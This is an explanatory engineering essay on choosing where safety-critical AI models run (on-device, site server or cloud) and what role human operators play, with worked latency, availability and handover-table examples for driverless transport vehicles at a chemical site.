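# Human control and edge or cloud deployment as design choices in safety-critical AI systems

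## The two design choices and why they depend on each other

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as an aircraft's flight control system or a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. Engineers start designing such a system from its hazards. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Whether software is safety-critical therefore depends on how it is used. Software that finds people in holiday photographs does no harm when it errs, but it becomes safety-critical when a driverless truck relies on it to find people in the road.

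Many of these systems now contain an AI model, a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Designers have to decide whether the model runs inside the machine that acts, on a nearby computer or in a distant data centre. They also have to decide what part a person plays while it runs. The person may do the work with the AI's help, supervise the AI, step in when the system requests it, or take no part.

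Both choices matter more for AI than for ordinary control software, because testing alone cannot show that a trained model is reliable enough. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with airliners. A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not occur in the whole operating life of an aircraft type, which means at most about one failure in a billion hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. A test of one aircraft system would therefore have to last about 115,000 years. Makers of conventional software make up for the limits of testing by understanding how the design works and why it is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is infeasible for a network with millions or billions of trained weights, so they would surround the model with simpler parts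 that guard it. They concede that some guards need machine learning too, since a guard on a driverless car must also detect other traffic.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, similarly argues that any safety case for using AI in a plant will mostly be about the system around the AI. Where the model runs and what role the person has are large parts of that system.

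### Where the model runs

An on-device model runs on hardware inside the vehicle, machine or instrument that uses it. Google DeepMind offers an on-device version of its robot model that is designed to work without network delay or an internet connection (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Running a model with billions of parameters on a robot is difficult because the robot can spare little power and weight for the computer, yet needs quick responses to handle objects (*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, 2026).

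A site server is a computer at the same location as the machines, which connect to it over a local network. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues call this an "edge server" in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), while other engineers use "edge" for the device itself. The difference matters for safety because a model needs a network only if it runs on the site server. A robot bolted to the floor can connect by cable, but a mobile robot needs a wireless connection.

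In a cloud placement, the model runs in a data centre that is usually operated by another company and reached over a wide-area network. The designer gains powerful processors but accepts delay, variation in delay and lost messages. The cloud's answer describes the scene as it was when the camera took the picture, and the scene may have changed by the time the machine acts on that answer.

Some designs split the work between the robot and another computer. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's system, described in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), ran the large part of its model in the cloud, and a small decoder on the robot's own computer turned the output into movements. The cloud part answered in under 160 milliseconds, and the whole path from camera image to movement command took about 250 milliseconds. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), heavy prediction may run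 on a nearby server, but the safety filter and the controller that brings the robot to a safe stop always run on board, and the robot never waits for the server. If the connection fails, the robot continues with a weaker controller that, according to the paper's argument, still respects its safety limits. Assessors of a "hybrid" system should therefore ask which parts run on the robot and what those parts can do without the connection.

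### What the person does

The human role runs from full involvement to none. Formal schemes divide it more finely, but five positions cover most designs.

- **The person acts.** The AI supplies information at most. A distant person who steers and brakes a vehicle in real time is doing remote driving.
- **The person approves.** The AI proposes an action, and nothing happens until an operator accepts it.
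- **The person supervises.** The AI acts within limits, for example by adjusting the flow through a pipe, and an operator can intervene or veto.
- **The person is on call.** The AI acts alone and asks for help when it meets a situation that it cannot settle. If the helper only advises and the automation keeps driving, engineers speak of remote assistance.
- **The person is absent.** Nobody is in a position to intervene in time.

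Adelard uses a similar scale. It expects fully autonomous AI in nuclear plants to remain confined, for now, to work with no safety significance or to settings where something external limits the harm, such as a robot in an enclosed space. Each step down the list saves labour but leaves the person knowing less about what the machine is currently doing.

Workers in the on-call role get few requests on an ordinary day, but a single event can trigger many at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo said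 that so many requests arrived together that replies came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that an individual car or worker did anything wrong; the requests were not independent, because the same power cut prompted them.

### Terms for failure

A failure mode is a specific way in which a part stops doing what the system needs from it. For example, a vehicle's vision model can miss a person or report one who isn't there, and a designer who makes one of these failures rarer may make the other more common. AI adds a difficulty because its requirements are often so general that, as Adelard points out, nobody has defined what would count as a failure.

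A fallback is what a system does when it can no longer work normally. In *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems*, Bychkov (2026) imagines a roadside computer that sends its images to a large cloud model and, as a fallback, switches to a smaller model of its own when the connection drops.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as places, weather, times of day and kinds of road. If a car's automation can drive on marked city streets but not through roadworks, roadworks are outside its ODD.

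People also use "minimal risk condition" and "safe state" interchangeably, which causes confusion. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation, describes a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the automation brings a vehicle when the trip cannot or should not continue. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A car that has pulled over to the side of the road is in a minimal risk condition, and probably also in a safe state if other drivers can get round it. Stolte and colleagues found that the standards were inconsistent, with one draft treating the terms as synonyms and a technical report distinguishing them. They keep the terms separate because a vehicle can carry out its planned stop and still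 leave people at unreasonable risk.

Stopping does not always put a vehicle in a safe state. In Wuhan, China, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped one evening in 2026, some of them in fast-moving traffic. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with vehicles passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. They gave the cause only as a "system malfunction", so the case is not evidence about lost links in particular.

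### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Stolte and colleagues use two quantities to classify how well a system copes with faults. The first is operability o(f), which for a combination of faults f is 1 if the system keeps working in a safe state, 0 if it stops working but stays in a safe state, and −1 otherwise. The second is the available performance p(f), which is compared with the nominal performance p₀, the level designers expect from a fault-free system.

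| Regime | Condition | What happens | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | o(f) = 1 and p(f) ≥ p₀ | Full service continues | Electronic steering with two motors, either of which is strong enough alone |
| Fail-degraded | o(f) = 1 and p(f) < p₀ | Reduced service continues safely | An engine's limp-home mode, which allows the trip to go on at lower speed |
| Fail-safe | o(f) = 0 | Service stops in a defined, safe condition | A faulty steering motor that goes slack while the other motor steers |
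| Fail-unsafe | o(f) = −1 | The system cannot keep a safe state | A car that loses its only means of steering at speed |

The steering motors appear twice because the label depends on whether it describes one motor or the whole steering system. A motor that goes slack when it fails is fail-safe because it stops working. The whole system is fail-operational if the remaining motor can supply the full range of force the car requires, and fail-degraded if it can supply less but still enough to drive safely. If there were no other motor, the slack one would leave the car without steering, which would be unsafe.

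Outside vehicles, *Enabling Next-Generation Cloud-Connected Bionic Limbs Through 5G Connectivity* (2025) proposes a fail-degraded artificial hand. While the network connection works, a powerful remote model lets the wearer move individual fingers. If the connection drops, a simple controller in the limb takes over that recognises only a few standard grasps, and the hand can signal the change to its wearer.

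Each label applies only to a stated combination of faults. A system can be fail-operational when one motor breaks and fail-unsafe when both do, and a single combination that nobody considered is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system. Bychkov's example of a roadside computer illustrates this with figures he chose for the purpose. He scores three designs between 0 and 1, weighting each function by its importance and marking it down for slow recovery. If only loss of the connection counts as a disturbance, the design that runs everything locally scores 1.00, because it never uses the connection. The design with a cloud model and a local fallback scores 0.945, because it needs 50 milliseconds to switch. Its accuracy then drops from 0.96 to 0.87, but this does not lower its score, because 0.87 is still above the required minimum. The cloud-only design scores 0.40.

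Bychkov then adds disturbances that reduce accuracy, such as noisy sensors. The local design falls to 0.40 because its small model started barely above the required accuracy of 0.85, while the mixed design stays at 0.945. Bychkov says the mixed design's stability is an assumption, so the numbers don't support mixed designs in general, but they are a good reason to list the faults before comparing placements.

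### One link, two losses

A designer may rely on a remote operator and the AI to back each other up. If the machine reaches both over the same link, losing that link can cut off both at once. This is a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several parts the designer had counted as independent.

The problem arises even when the automation is on board. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless car that arrives at roadworks outside its ODD. The car calls a remote operator, who begins to guide it through. Halfway along, the connection degrades until the operator can no longer control the car. The automation cannot take over because it was never meant to work there. The car might hit a construction worker, or brake with full force and be hit from behind.

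If that car's model ran in the cloud, a lost link would remove both the driving model and the remote helper, even on an ordinary street without roadworks and well inside the ODD. The car would have only its onboard systems left. A second network would be of limited help because, as Brettin and colleagues observe, coverage and congestion depend on masts and network traffic that the vehicle's maker does not control. They would therefore allow remote operation only where the vehicle can perform a suitable stopping manoeuvre by itself.

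The person's location can matter as much as the model's. When the network fails, the wearer of the artificial hand loses the remote model but still controls the hand, which becomes clumsier. A site server keeps working when the site loses its internet connection, but if the vehicles use one wireless network to reach both the server and the operators' desks, a fault in that network cuts them off from both.

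The two choices also depend on each other in ordinary operation. A computer small enough to fit in the machine limits the size of the model, and Jiang and colleagues note that larger robot models tend to do their tasks more accurately. A designer who moves the model on board to avoid relying on the link may therefore end up with a less capable model that needs a person's help more often, and that help comes over the same link. How much more often will differ from system to system and can only be found by testing the particular model.

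### A worked example

This example is invented, but Adelard lists a similar one, in which autonomous vehicles carry nuclear material around a site. Here, two remote operators oversee 40 driverless transport vehicles at a chemical site. Each vehicle travels at 5 metres per second, brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and has sensors that reach 12 metres ahead. The model that recognises obstacles and triggers braking could run on each vehicle, on a server at the site or in the cloud.

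If the model runs on the vehicle, a lost link cuts off the operators but not the AI. If the model runs in the cloud, the same loss can cut off both, leaving the vehicle with only whatever simpler equipment it carries. If the model runs on the site server, whether the vehicle keeps the AI depends on which network fails.

The operators cannot watch 40 vehicles closely at once, so they will mostly be on call. The obvious fallback is to brake and stand still, which is probably safe on an empty road. But a vehicle that stops beside a chemical leak or blocks the fire crew's route still endangers people, even though it has reached a minimal risk condition. Whether the 12 metres of vision is enough also depends on more than the brakes, because the vehicle keeps rolling while an image travels to the model and the command to brake travels back.

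## Listing the control states and the handovers between them

A control state is who or what decides and acts at a given moment. One of the site vehicles might drive itself for an hour, wait at an obstacle until an operator responds, follow the operator's advice around it and then drive itself again. A handover is a transfer of control between these states. Designers should list the states and handovers before they choose where the model runs, because the list shows which parts have to keep working when the link fails.

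### The procedure

The list consists of two tables. The first has a row for every control state, where the designer names who perceives the surroundings, who decides what to do, who acts and who can veto the action. "The operator" is too vague if one operator sits in a control room and another stands beside the machine. The table must also include the uninteresting states, such as waiting for an answer or being moved by hand after a breakdown.

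The second table has a row for every handover, with its trigger, its time limit and what happens if the receiver does not respond. Six states allow 6 × 5 = 30 handovers, counting each direction separately. Most will be impossible or forbidden, but going through all of them is worthwhile because whoever crosses one out is claiming that something prevents it.

Control often passes to a person. Adelard points out that any monitor that detects a problem needs a recovery strategy, and that conventional software can rarely do the AI's job, since the designer would otherwise have used it from the start. The monitor will therefore probably hand over to a human, who may be busy or away from the desk.

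Control also has to return to the vehicle, and *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) sets out a sequence for this based on interviews with experts. The remote operator chooses whether to drive or advise, then deals with the situation while the vehicle checks whether its confidence is high enough to drive itself. Control returns when the operator requests it, when the vehicle offers to take over, or automatically. The operator then watches the vehicle drive before disconnecting.

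The interviews left open whether the operator or the vehicle starts the takeover, which matters for the trigger column. If the vehicle has to request help, it won't do so when it fails to detect a problem. Relying on the operator to step in unprompted means the operator must already be watching. The paper also describes switching between self-driving and remote operation while the vehicle is moving as unexplored, so a cautious designer will require the vehicle to stop first.

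### Schemes to start from

Adelard's four levels of autonomy can supply a first draft of the rows:

- **Information.** The AI gives operators facts and leaves the interpretation to them. They may spot a wrong fact, but they will find it harder to notice that the AI has left something out.
- **Advice.** The AI suggests actions, and an operator must actively accept one before anything happens. Operators may trust it too much after a good run on easy cases, or ignore it after too many false alarms.
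- **Limited control.** The AI takes simple actions itself, such as moving one actuator, and an operator can intervene or veto. The designer can at least list the possible wrong outputs, for example a value that is too high, even if nobody can predict when they will occur.
- **Full autonomy.** The AI plans long sequences of actions across several systems, with little oversight. Nobody can list all the sequences in advance, so a monitor can often react only once the system has entered an unsafe state.

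Adelard warns that one system may show features of several levels. A site vehicle is fully autonomous while it drives itself, but it is giving advice when it proposes a detour and waits for approval. No single level fits the vehicle, so each of its states should have a level.

SAE J3016 distinguishes remote assistance, where a person only advises and does so only when the automation cannot manage a situation, from remote driving, where the person performs all or part of the driving task. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary, adds that the remote driver has the authority to overrule the automation and that remote driving does not count as driving automation.

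The design depends more on the link when the link carries steering commands than when it carries only advice. Advice that reaches a waiting vehicle three seconds late prolongs the wait by three seconds, but a site vehicle travels 15 metres before a steering command with the same delay reaches it.

Sources differ on what to call a person who watches the vehicle drive and can only stop it. The British Standards Institution's 2022 vocabulary followed J3016's definition of remote driving, but BSI (2023) widened it to include monitoring the road with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) treats pressing a stop button as a separate task, "remote intervention". A designer can avoid choosing between these definitions by giving this person a separate row, but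 whether the state is legal may still depend on the label. Wolf and colleagues had to adapt their state diagram to German law, which prohibited remote driving at the time. According to Brettin and colleagues, Germany has since issued a regulation that permits it.

ISO's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) describes the handover in more detail than any of these schemes, and it covers AI systems of any kind. The full text costs 159 Swiss francs, but a free preview of ISO's 2023 draft contains the main definitions. A *control point* is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch. A *controller* is an authorised human or other external agent. A transfer of control consists of *engagement*, in which a controller takes over a set of control points, and *disengagement*, in which a controller releases them.

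In a handover, the old controller must release control and the new one must take it, and the transfer can fail in either order. If the old controller releases first, neither controls the brakes until the new one takes over. If the new controller takes over first, both may send commands, and those commands may conflict. Each row of the handover table should therefore give the order of the two steps and the message that confirms the second.

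The draft also says that there can be uncertainty on both sides during a transfer. An operator may not know whether the vehicle has accepted a command, for example, and the vehicle may be unable to detect whether anyone is looking at its pictures. The draft counts uncertain states as unsafe. This is stricter than Stolte and colleagues' test of unreasonable risk, under which a parked vehicle might be in a safe state even if nobody knew who controlled it. The stricter rule suits a handover table better, because the vehicle may not stay parked.

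Finally, a designer needs the draft's term *cost of control*, which covers the resources control uses, such as time and energy, and its effects on the surroundings. The introduction recommends considering the cost of transfers too. For example, if every request for help stops a vehicle on the site's only road, the vehicles behind it have to wait too.

### Oversight and control

The veto column is easy to fill in wrongly, because a person who can see a problem may be unable to intervene. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which regulations often conflate. *Control* is operational, takes place before or during the system's operation and aims to prevent failures. *Oversight* takes place afterwards or belongs to management and policy, and it aims to detect failures, correct them or give people a reason to avoid future ones. Oversight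 can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control, as when a person who hears an alarm stops the machine.

The boundary between control and oversight is not sharp. Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which a person monitors the system in real time and intervenes. They accept that a manager could describe the inspector at the end of a production line either as overseeing the line or as part of its control. Under either description, they hold that such monitoring can work only if the supervisor understands what the system is doing and can intervene before the harm occurs. A car's fuel injection is too fast for anyone to do this, so engineers set its limits in advance.

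Suppose an operator watches a site vehicle on a screen with a finger on the stop button. At 5 metres per second, with braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs v²/2a = 5 metres to stop. If a worker steps into the road 12 metres ahead, at the limit of the sensors' range, braking has to begin within the first 7 metres, which the vehicle covers in 1.4 seconds. In that time the picture has to reach the control room, the operator has to understand it and press the button, and the command has to reach the vehicle. Each operator is also responsible for 20 vehicles and may be looking at another screen. This design cannot rely on the operator to protect the worker, whatever takeover times people achieve in tests. The operator can oversee the vehicle but doesn't control this hazard, so the table should not list a veto for it.

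The same button does give the operator control over slower hazards. If a gas alarm sounds 200 metres up the road, there are 39 seconds before the vehicle must brake. The veto column should therefore name the hazards that the operator has time to act on.

When an operator's veto would come too late, the designer can add a faster control, such as an automatic brake, or slow the vehicle down. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle stops in 0.8 metres, which leaves the operator 5.6 seconds to veto. Adelard similarly recommends weighing risks and benefits when deciding whether to reduce an AI's autonomy so that operators keep adequate control.

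Manheim and Homewood also want designers to record the conditions under which each method of supervision works. These conditions are worth adding to the state table because they can change while the software stays the same. In one of their examples, supervision of a self-driving car depends on an occupant who can take over in heavy rain. This no longer works if the owner uses the car to transport children.

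### What the levels leave out

A common objection to levels of automation is that they describe normal operation and offer little help once something has failed. The standards largely support this objection. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the ISO counterpart of J3016, bases its levels on the role each party is designed to play, regardless of what that party actually does. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Brettin and colleagues note that J3016 leaves lost connections to a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in lane, and places failure mitigation outside its scope.

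More detail alone does not solve the problem. Wolf and colleagues' state diagram covers all the driving-related tasks of a remote operator, but they assume that the vehicle always reaches a suitable stopped condition safely. Another gap, according to Manheim and Homewood, is that levels concentrate on who decides and who acts, whereas many of the failures critics describe begin earlier, when a person loses track of the situation. The "perceives" column is there for that reason.

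The objection holds for the levels, but a state table can include what they omit. For each handover, the designer asks what happens if the trigger never comes, if the receiver answers late or not at all, and if the two sides disagree about who has control. If any answer doesn't lead to a state in the first table, the design is incomplete. Brettin and colleagues do this by adding unwanted states to their diagram, such as automation that drives outside its ODD without detecting it, and an "undefined state" that follows if anything then fails.

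Such a table still contains only the failures that someone thought of. Missing triggers are a particular problem, because the automation may not detect that it has left its ODD. Adelard doubts that a monitor can always check this. For example, current technology may not be able to tell whether a camera image meets the lighting conditions the model needs. Adelard suggests narrowing the ODD to make it easier to check, or changing the surroundings, such as by adding lamps. Brettin and colleagues warn that a vehicle near the edge of its ODD might also switch in and out of automation repeatedly. A designer can reduce this by making the condition for resuming automation stricter than the condition for stopping it.

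### The tables for the site vehicles

Contractors have dug a trench beside one of the roads at the chemical site. The AI cannot handle the narrow gap remaining, so the site team marks that stretch as outside the ODD on the vehicles' map. Vehicles stop before it and call an operator. Designers of real vehicles like these could also consult ISO's *Remote support for low speed automated driving systems* (2025), which covers automated vehicles on predefined routes. The first draft of the list has five control states.

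| Control state | Perceives | Decides | Acts | Can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | AI | AI | AI | Operator, for slow hazards |
| Waiting for help | AI | AI, which keeps the vehicle still | AI, through the brakes | Worker on the spot |
| Remote assistance | AI and operator | Operator approves a path; AI chooses the speed | AI | Operator or AI |
| Remote driving | Operator, through the cameras | Operator | Operator, over the link | Nobody |
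| Local control | Worker beside the vehicle | Worker | Worker, with a handheld controller | Operator, while the link works |

The table below lists the main handovers. The time limits are invented, apart from the 1.4 seconds calculated above.

| Handover | Trigger | Time limit | If the receiver does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone to waiting for help | Unknown obstacle or marked stretch ahead | Braking begins within 1.4 seconds | An automatic brake stops the vehicle |
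| Waiting for help to remote assistance | Vehicle calls an operator | 60 seconds | The call goes to the other operator, then to a site worker |
| Remote assistance to remote driving | Operator asks to steer while the vehicle stands still | 5 seconds | The vehicle keeps its brakes on |
| Remote driving to driving alone | Operator offers control back beyond the trench, at a standstill | 5 seconds | The operator keeps control |
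| Waiting for help to local control | Nobody answers, or an operator sends a worker | 10 minutes | The site manager closes the road |
| Remote driving to driving alone | Link fails beside the trench | 0.5 seconds without a command | **No defined state** |

In the last row, the designer first wrote that the AI would take over, the same mistake as in Brettin and colleagues' roadworks example. The vehicle might keep moving on its last command or steer towards the people in the trench.

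The repair adds a sixth state, *controlled stop*. A simple controller on the vehicle applies the brakes when no command has arrived for half a second. It detects only missing commands, so it cannot choose a good place to stop. The designer therefore has to make stopping acceptable anywhere along the trench, and allows remote driving there only on that condition. Brettin and colleagues generalize this idea into a rule, the teleoperation ODD.

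Two restrictions achieve this at the site. Vehicles beside the trench are limited to 1 metre per second. At that speed, a vehicle rolls 0.5 metres after its last command before the controller reacts, and another 0.2 metres while it brakes. At full speed, it would need 7.5 metres to stop. Operators also let only one vehicle at a time into the marked stretch, so that nothing can run into that vehicle from behind.

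The vehicle also needs ways to leave the new state. If the link returns, the operator must confirm that the picture is current before remote driving resumes, and the vehicle must discard any delayed commands. If the link stays down for two minutes, a worker goes to the vehicle and takes local control. That limit would have to be shorter if the stopped vehicle could block the fire crew's route.

The tables don't specify where the AI runs. If it ran in the cloud, "driving alone" would need the controlled stop too, on every road at the site. The stop would have to work at 5 metres per second, with 7.5 metres of clear road in front and other vehicles behind.

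## Choosing where the model runs

A designer can decide where the site vehicles' AI should run by checking response time, availability, the size of model the task needs, power and heat, data rules and cost. Each function needs its own check, because the AI that brakes for a worker and the AI that plans tomorrow's routes don't have to run in the same place.

### Response time

A vehicle that has to brake first rolls on at its speed v for as long as the delay t lasts, which takes it v·t metres. It then brakes with a deceleration a. Its speed falls evenly to zero in v/a seconds, so its average speed is v/2 and it covers another v²/2a metres. The stopping distance is therefore

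d = v·t + v²/2a

At full speed, the site vehicle takes 5 metres to brake. A delay of 50 milliseconds brings the total stopping distance to 5.25 metres, 150 milliseconds to 5.75 metres and 2 seconds to 15 metres. The longest tolerable delay is 1.4 seconds, the same as for the operator with the stop button, and it leaves no margin for a wet road or worn brakes.

That delay runs from the moment an obstacle comes into range until the brakes take effect, so it includes more than the model's computing time. In *Leveraging Cloud Computing to Make Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (Schafhalter, Kalra and colleagues, 2023), the simulated car braked only after its detector had found the obstacle in three consecutive images. Under that rule, a detector that takes half a second per image is too slow for the site vehicle.

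A remote model adds the network. Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *TURBO*, a later study of cloud help for driverless cars, write the total as

T = t_exec + t_RTT + S/b

where t_exec is the computing time, t_RTT the round trip of a very small message, S the size of the input and b the bandwidth. Designers easily forget the last term. Take a mid-sized detector from the study, a deadline of 150 milliseconds and a round trip of 20. Preparing the picture on the car takes 25 milliseconds and the data-centre processor needs 30, which leaves 75 milliseconds to send 25.2 megabits. One uncompressed camera would thus need 336 megabits per second, while the literature had led the researchers to expect 80 to 160 from 5G in a moving car. Compression makes the transfer feasible, at some cost in time and accuracy.

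The longest delays matter most, and an average doesn't show them. For the 2023 study, Schafhalter and colleagues drove through San Francisco with a laptop that sent messages over 5G to a cloud server at the data rate of high-definition video. The table applies their round-trip times to the site vehicle and leaves out the model's computing time.

| Share of messages back by then | Round trip | Stopping distance at 5 m/s |
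|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68 ms | 5.3 m |
| 90% | 336 ms | 6.7 m |
| 99% | 3,027 ms | 20.1 m |

At the median delay, the vehicle stops with more than 6 metres to spare, but with the delay of the slowest 1% of messages, it hits the obstacle before it begins to brake. One late message would do little harm if the next arrived a thirtieth of a second later, but slow messages on a mobile network tend to come in runs. If each of the 40 vehicles brakes for something ten times a day, and 1% of those 400 occasions fall in a slow spell, braking would be late four times a day. A private network on the site might do much better, but the designer would have to measure it at the busiest hour and where the connection is worst.

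A deadline limits the delay, as the half-second rule for missing steering commands does in the controlled stop. For a remote model, the time has to be counted from when the camera takes the picture, because answers can arrive at regular intervals and still all be two seconds old. But on the San Francisco connection, between 1% and 10% of messages would have missed a half-second deadline, so a vehicle with no other source of answers would keep stopping.

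### Availability

Availability is the share of time a service works, and response time describes it only during that time. All the inputs in the next table are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for the site.

| Placement | Assumed inputs | Loss per year | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Link 99.5% available, cloud service 99.9% | 52.5 hours | All 40 at once |
| Site server | Local network 99.9% available; server fails every 20,000 hours and takes 4 hours to repair | 10.5 hours | All 40 at once |
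| On-device | Computer fails every 20,000 hours and takes 4 hours to repair | 1.75 hours per vehicle | One at a time |

The vehicle needs both the link and the cloud service, so their joint availability is 0.995 × 0.999 = 0.994. The remaining 0.6% of a year's 8,760 hours is about 52.5 hours of downtime. An on-board computer fails 8,760/20,000 = 0.44 times a year on average, and at 4 hours per failure, its downtime is 1.75 hours a year.

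Across the fleet, running the model in the cloud loses 2,100 vehicle-hours a year, and running it on the vehicles loses 70. The timing of the failures matters as much as the total. With on-board computers, a vehicle breaks down about every three weeks, which two operators can handle, whereas a cloud failure leaves 40 vehicles needing attention at once. The on-board figure assumes that vehicles fail independently, which would not hold if every vehicle received a faulty software update.

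An availability percentage also doesn't show how long each interruption lasts. The 52.5 hours could be a single outage over one weekend, or about 260 dropouts a day of 2 seconds each, which is longer than the 1.4 seconds the vehicle can tolerate. The single outage stops production, while the short dropouts could injure somebody on any day of the year. A designer should therefore ask the network operator for the lengths of past interruptions as well as the percentage.

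Renting a second cloud service cuts yearly downtime only from 52.5 to 43.8 hours, assuming the two services fail independently. Both would be down at the same time for only a millionth of the year, but the link would still be down for 0.5% of it.

*FogROS2-FT* (Chen, Hari and colleagues, 2024) makes cloud robotics fault-tolerant by sending every request to several cloud servers and using whichever answer comes first. The robot can then use cheap rented machines that the provider may switch off without warning. Such a machine runs for 15 hours on average and takes up to 20 minutes to replace, so it is unavailable up to about 2.2% of the time. If two machines fail independently, both are unavailable less than 0.05% of the time. The pair cost $0.34 an hour for object detection, against $0.40 for one ordinary server.

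The replicas also reduced slow responses. When the researchers added 100 milliseconds of delay to one of two regions, object detection with both servers was 2.1 times as fast on average as with the slowed server alone, and 3.9 times as fast at the 99th percentile. A robot arm kept moving boxes while they shut down one server and then the other. However, the requests in the timing tests came from a workstation on a wired connection, and the method assumes independent faults and a stable connection to at least one server. Chen and colleagues name the shared link as the remaining single point of failure. A related paper, *FogROS2-PLR* (2024), states the trade-off as a theorem that a cloud robot can have at most two of reliable response times, a single deployment and commodity infrastructure.

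### The size of model the task needs

The main attraction of the cloud is that it can run a bigger model. Tests on pictures from the actual site can show whether the task needs one. The designer looks for the smallest model that does the job well enough, then works out where it can run.

*TURBO* timed object detectors of increasing size from the EfficientDet family on an NVIDIA Orin, the kind of processor used in production cars, and on an NVIDIA H100 in a data centre. The last column below applies the Orin times to the site vehicle, assuming it brakes after a single detection.

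| Detector | On board (Orin) | Data centre (H100) | Stopping distance if on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 136 ms | 32 ms | 5.7 m |
| D4 | 548 ms | 45 ms | 7.7 m |
| D6 | 1,387 ms | 72 ms | 11.9 m |
| D7x | 2,363 ms | 116 ms | 16.8 m |

D7x is too slow to run on the vehicle. D6 could run there in theory, but it would leave only 13 milliseconds for everything else, which is too little in practice. In the data centre, D7x takes 116 milliseconds, and with the median network round trip in San Francisco, the vehicle would stop in 5.9 metres. Schafhalter and colleagues note that better-tuned software could shorten these times.

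The larger model detects more objects. In one street scene from the study, D7x found a pedestrian at the side of the road whom D1 missed, although D7x also drew a wrong box around one of the distant vehicles. But the usual accuracy score averages over many kinds of object at many distances, and a vehicle that sees 12 metres ahead gains nothing from better recognition of cars 100 metres away. The relevant measure here is how often each detector misses a person within 12 metres.

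Engineers increasingly use vision-language-action (VLA) models for robots that handle objects. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a newer computer for robots. A single call to a model took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds, and the number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation in time. Two models with 3.1 and 3.8 billion parameters differed in speed by a factor of 53, because the slower one generates its movements as 208 tokens, one after another, while the faster one refines a whole sequence of movements in a few steps.

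Software also made a large difference. Compilation, a specialised runtime and lower numerical precision together sped up π0.5, a widely used model, by a factor of 7.2. A designer who finds a model too slow for on-board use should therefore try other software, or a model that generates movements differently, before moving it to a server. Lower precision changes the model's arithmetic, so the designer has to repeat the accuracy tests afterwards.

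### Power, data and cost

*Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran et al., 2026) lists cost, space, timing and power among the tight limits on embedded safety-critical systems, and warns that large models may exceed the timing limits. The Thor draws between 40 and 130 watts. The RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card that runs π0.5 about six times as fast, may draw 450 watts. At 130 watts, a ten-hour shift uses 1.3 kilowatt-hours of battery energy. A transport vehicle can probably spare that, but a small mobile robot may not be able to. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which on-board inference shortened a robot's working time by up to 45%.

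A processor's speed also depends on how much power it can draw. *Cross-Platform Scaling of Vision-Language-Action Models from Edge to Cloud GPUs* (2025) found that an Orin in its highest power mode could outperform older data-centre processors. The same board is slower in a lower mode, and processors generally slow down when they overheat. The timing test should therefore use the power mode the vehicle will run in and the hottest conditions it will operate in.

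Data rules can determine where the model runs, regardless of other factors. Xu and colleagues mention camera pictures too sensitive to send to a remote server as one reason to run a model on the robot. The site vehicles photograph workers, and perhaps equipment that the owner would rather keep confidential. If the pictures may not leave the site, the model can't run in the cloud, and the operators can't work from a control room elsewhere, because they need the same pictures. Checking this takes one conversation with the site's owner and its lawyers, so it makes sense to do it first.

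Schafhalter and colleagues estimate that remote resources for one car cost $5.27 an hour, with $2.78 going to the network and $2.49 to an H100 GPU. For 40 vehicles each working 4,000 hours a year, that would be about $840,000 a year. The actual cost should be lower, because vehicles can share processors. But it is in addition to the cost of the on-board computer, unless the designer does without a fallback model.

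A site server spreads the cost better. Adamopoulos and colleagues served 64 robots and eight different models from one server with four processors, and 98% of requests met their deadlines. Over Wi-Fi 7, a server returned answers up to three times as fast as a Thor on the robot. The other 2% of requests would need attention on the site vehicles. If each of 40 vehicles sent ten pictures a second, eight answers would be late every second across the fleet. Whether this is dangerous depends on how late they are and whether one vehicle gets several in a row.

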